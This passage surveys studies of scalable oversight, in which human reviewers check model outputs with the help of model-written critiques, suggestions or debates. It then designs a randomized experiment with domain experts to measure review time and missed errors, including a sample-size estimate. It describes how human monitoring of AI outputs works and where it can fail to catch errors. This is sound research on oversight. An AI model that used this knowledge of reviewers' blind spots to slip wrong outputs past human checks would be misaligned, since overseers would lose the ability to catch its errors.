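In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) allowed much longer reviews. Thirty-two graduates answered hard mathematics and English questions after reading two answers by a model, with or without two critiques the model had written of those answers. With the larger of two Qwen models, the critiques cut the average time from 25.4 to 21.3 minutes in mathematics and from 16.6 to 15.5 in English. With the smaller model, reviews took up to a minute longer with critiques than without. Critiques raised accuracy in three of the four comparisons and lowered it in the other.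 Reading the critiques may have used up much of the time they saved.

Reviewers don't always work faster when a model suggests the answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), people who labelled text with a model's suggestions were no faster than those without, though the group with suggestions also had to rate each one. DREAM's reviewers were more accurate when they read the debate, but Ban and colleagues compared accuracy and agreement, not time.

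### An experiment with experts

No one seems to have published a test of these options with domain experts. Such a test would randomly assign each expert review to one of three conditions:

- **Output alone:** the expert reads the model's output with no debate.
- **Disputed point:** the expert sees the one claim in dispute and each side's evidence for it, and can open the full output.
- **Full debate:** the expert sees the output and the whole transcript.

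The experts should have no time limit. The researchers would record the minutes spent, the verdict and whether the expert opened the full output. They would report accuracy separately for right and wrong outputs, because the highlights in *HoT* raised accuracy on right outputs but lowered it on wrong ones. Some wrong outputs should have their error outside the disputed point, or the test could not detect the main risk of narrowing the review. Other experts, who had not seen the debates, would set the correct verdicts.

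Elasky and colleagues' model judges did as well with only the critic's opening message as with the full debate. An experiment with people still needs to test the full debate as a separate condition, because results from model judges may not apply to them. Carro and colleagues found that the same debates helped people but often failed to help weaker models.

Measuring how many errors experts miss would take far more reviews than measuring how long they spend on each item. To reliably detect a drop from 80% to 70% in the share of wrong outputs that experts catch, the test would need about 290 reviews of wrong outputs in each condition. If 40% of flagged outputs are wrong, that means about 2,200 reviews in total, or roughly 1,100 hours at half an hour each.

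A company that already sends flagged items to experts could run the test at much lower cost by randomly varying what the experts see. It already pays for those reviews, so the main extra expense would be a second, independent review of a random sample from each condition to find errors the first reviewer missed.
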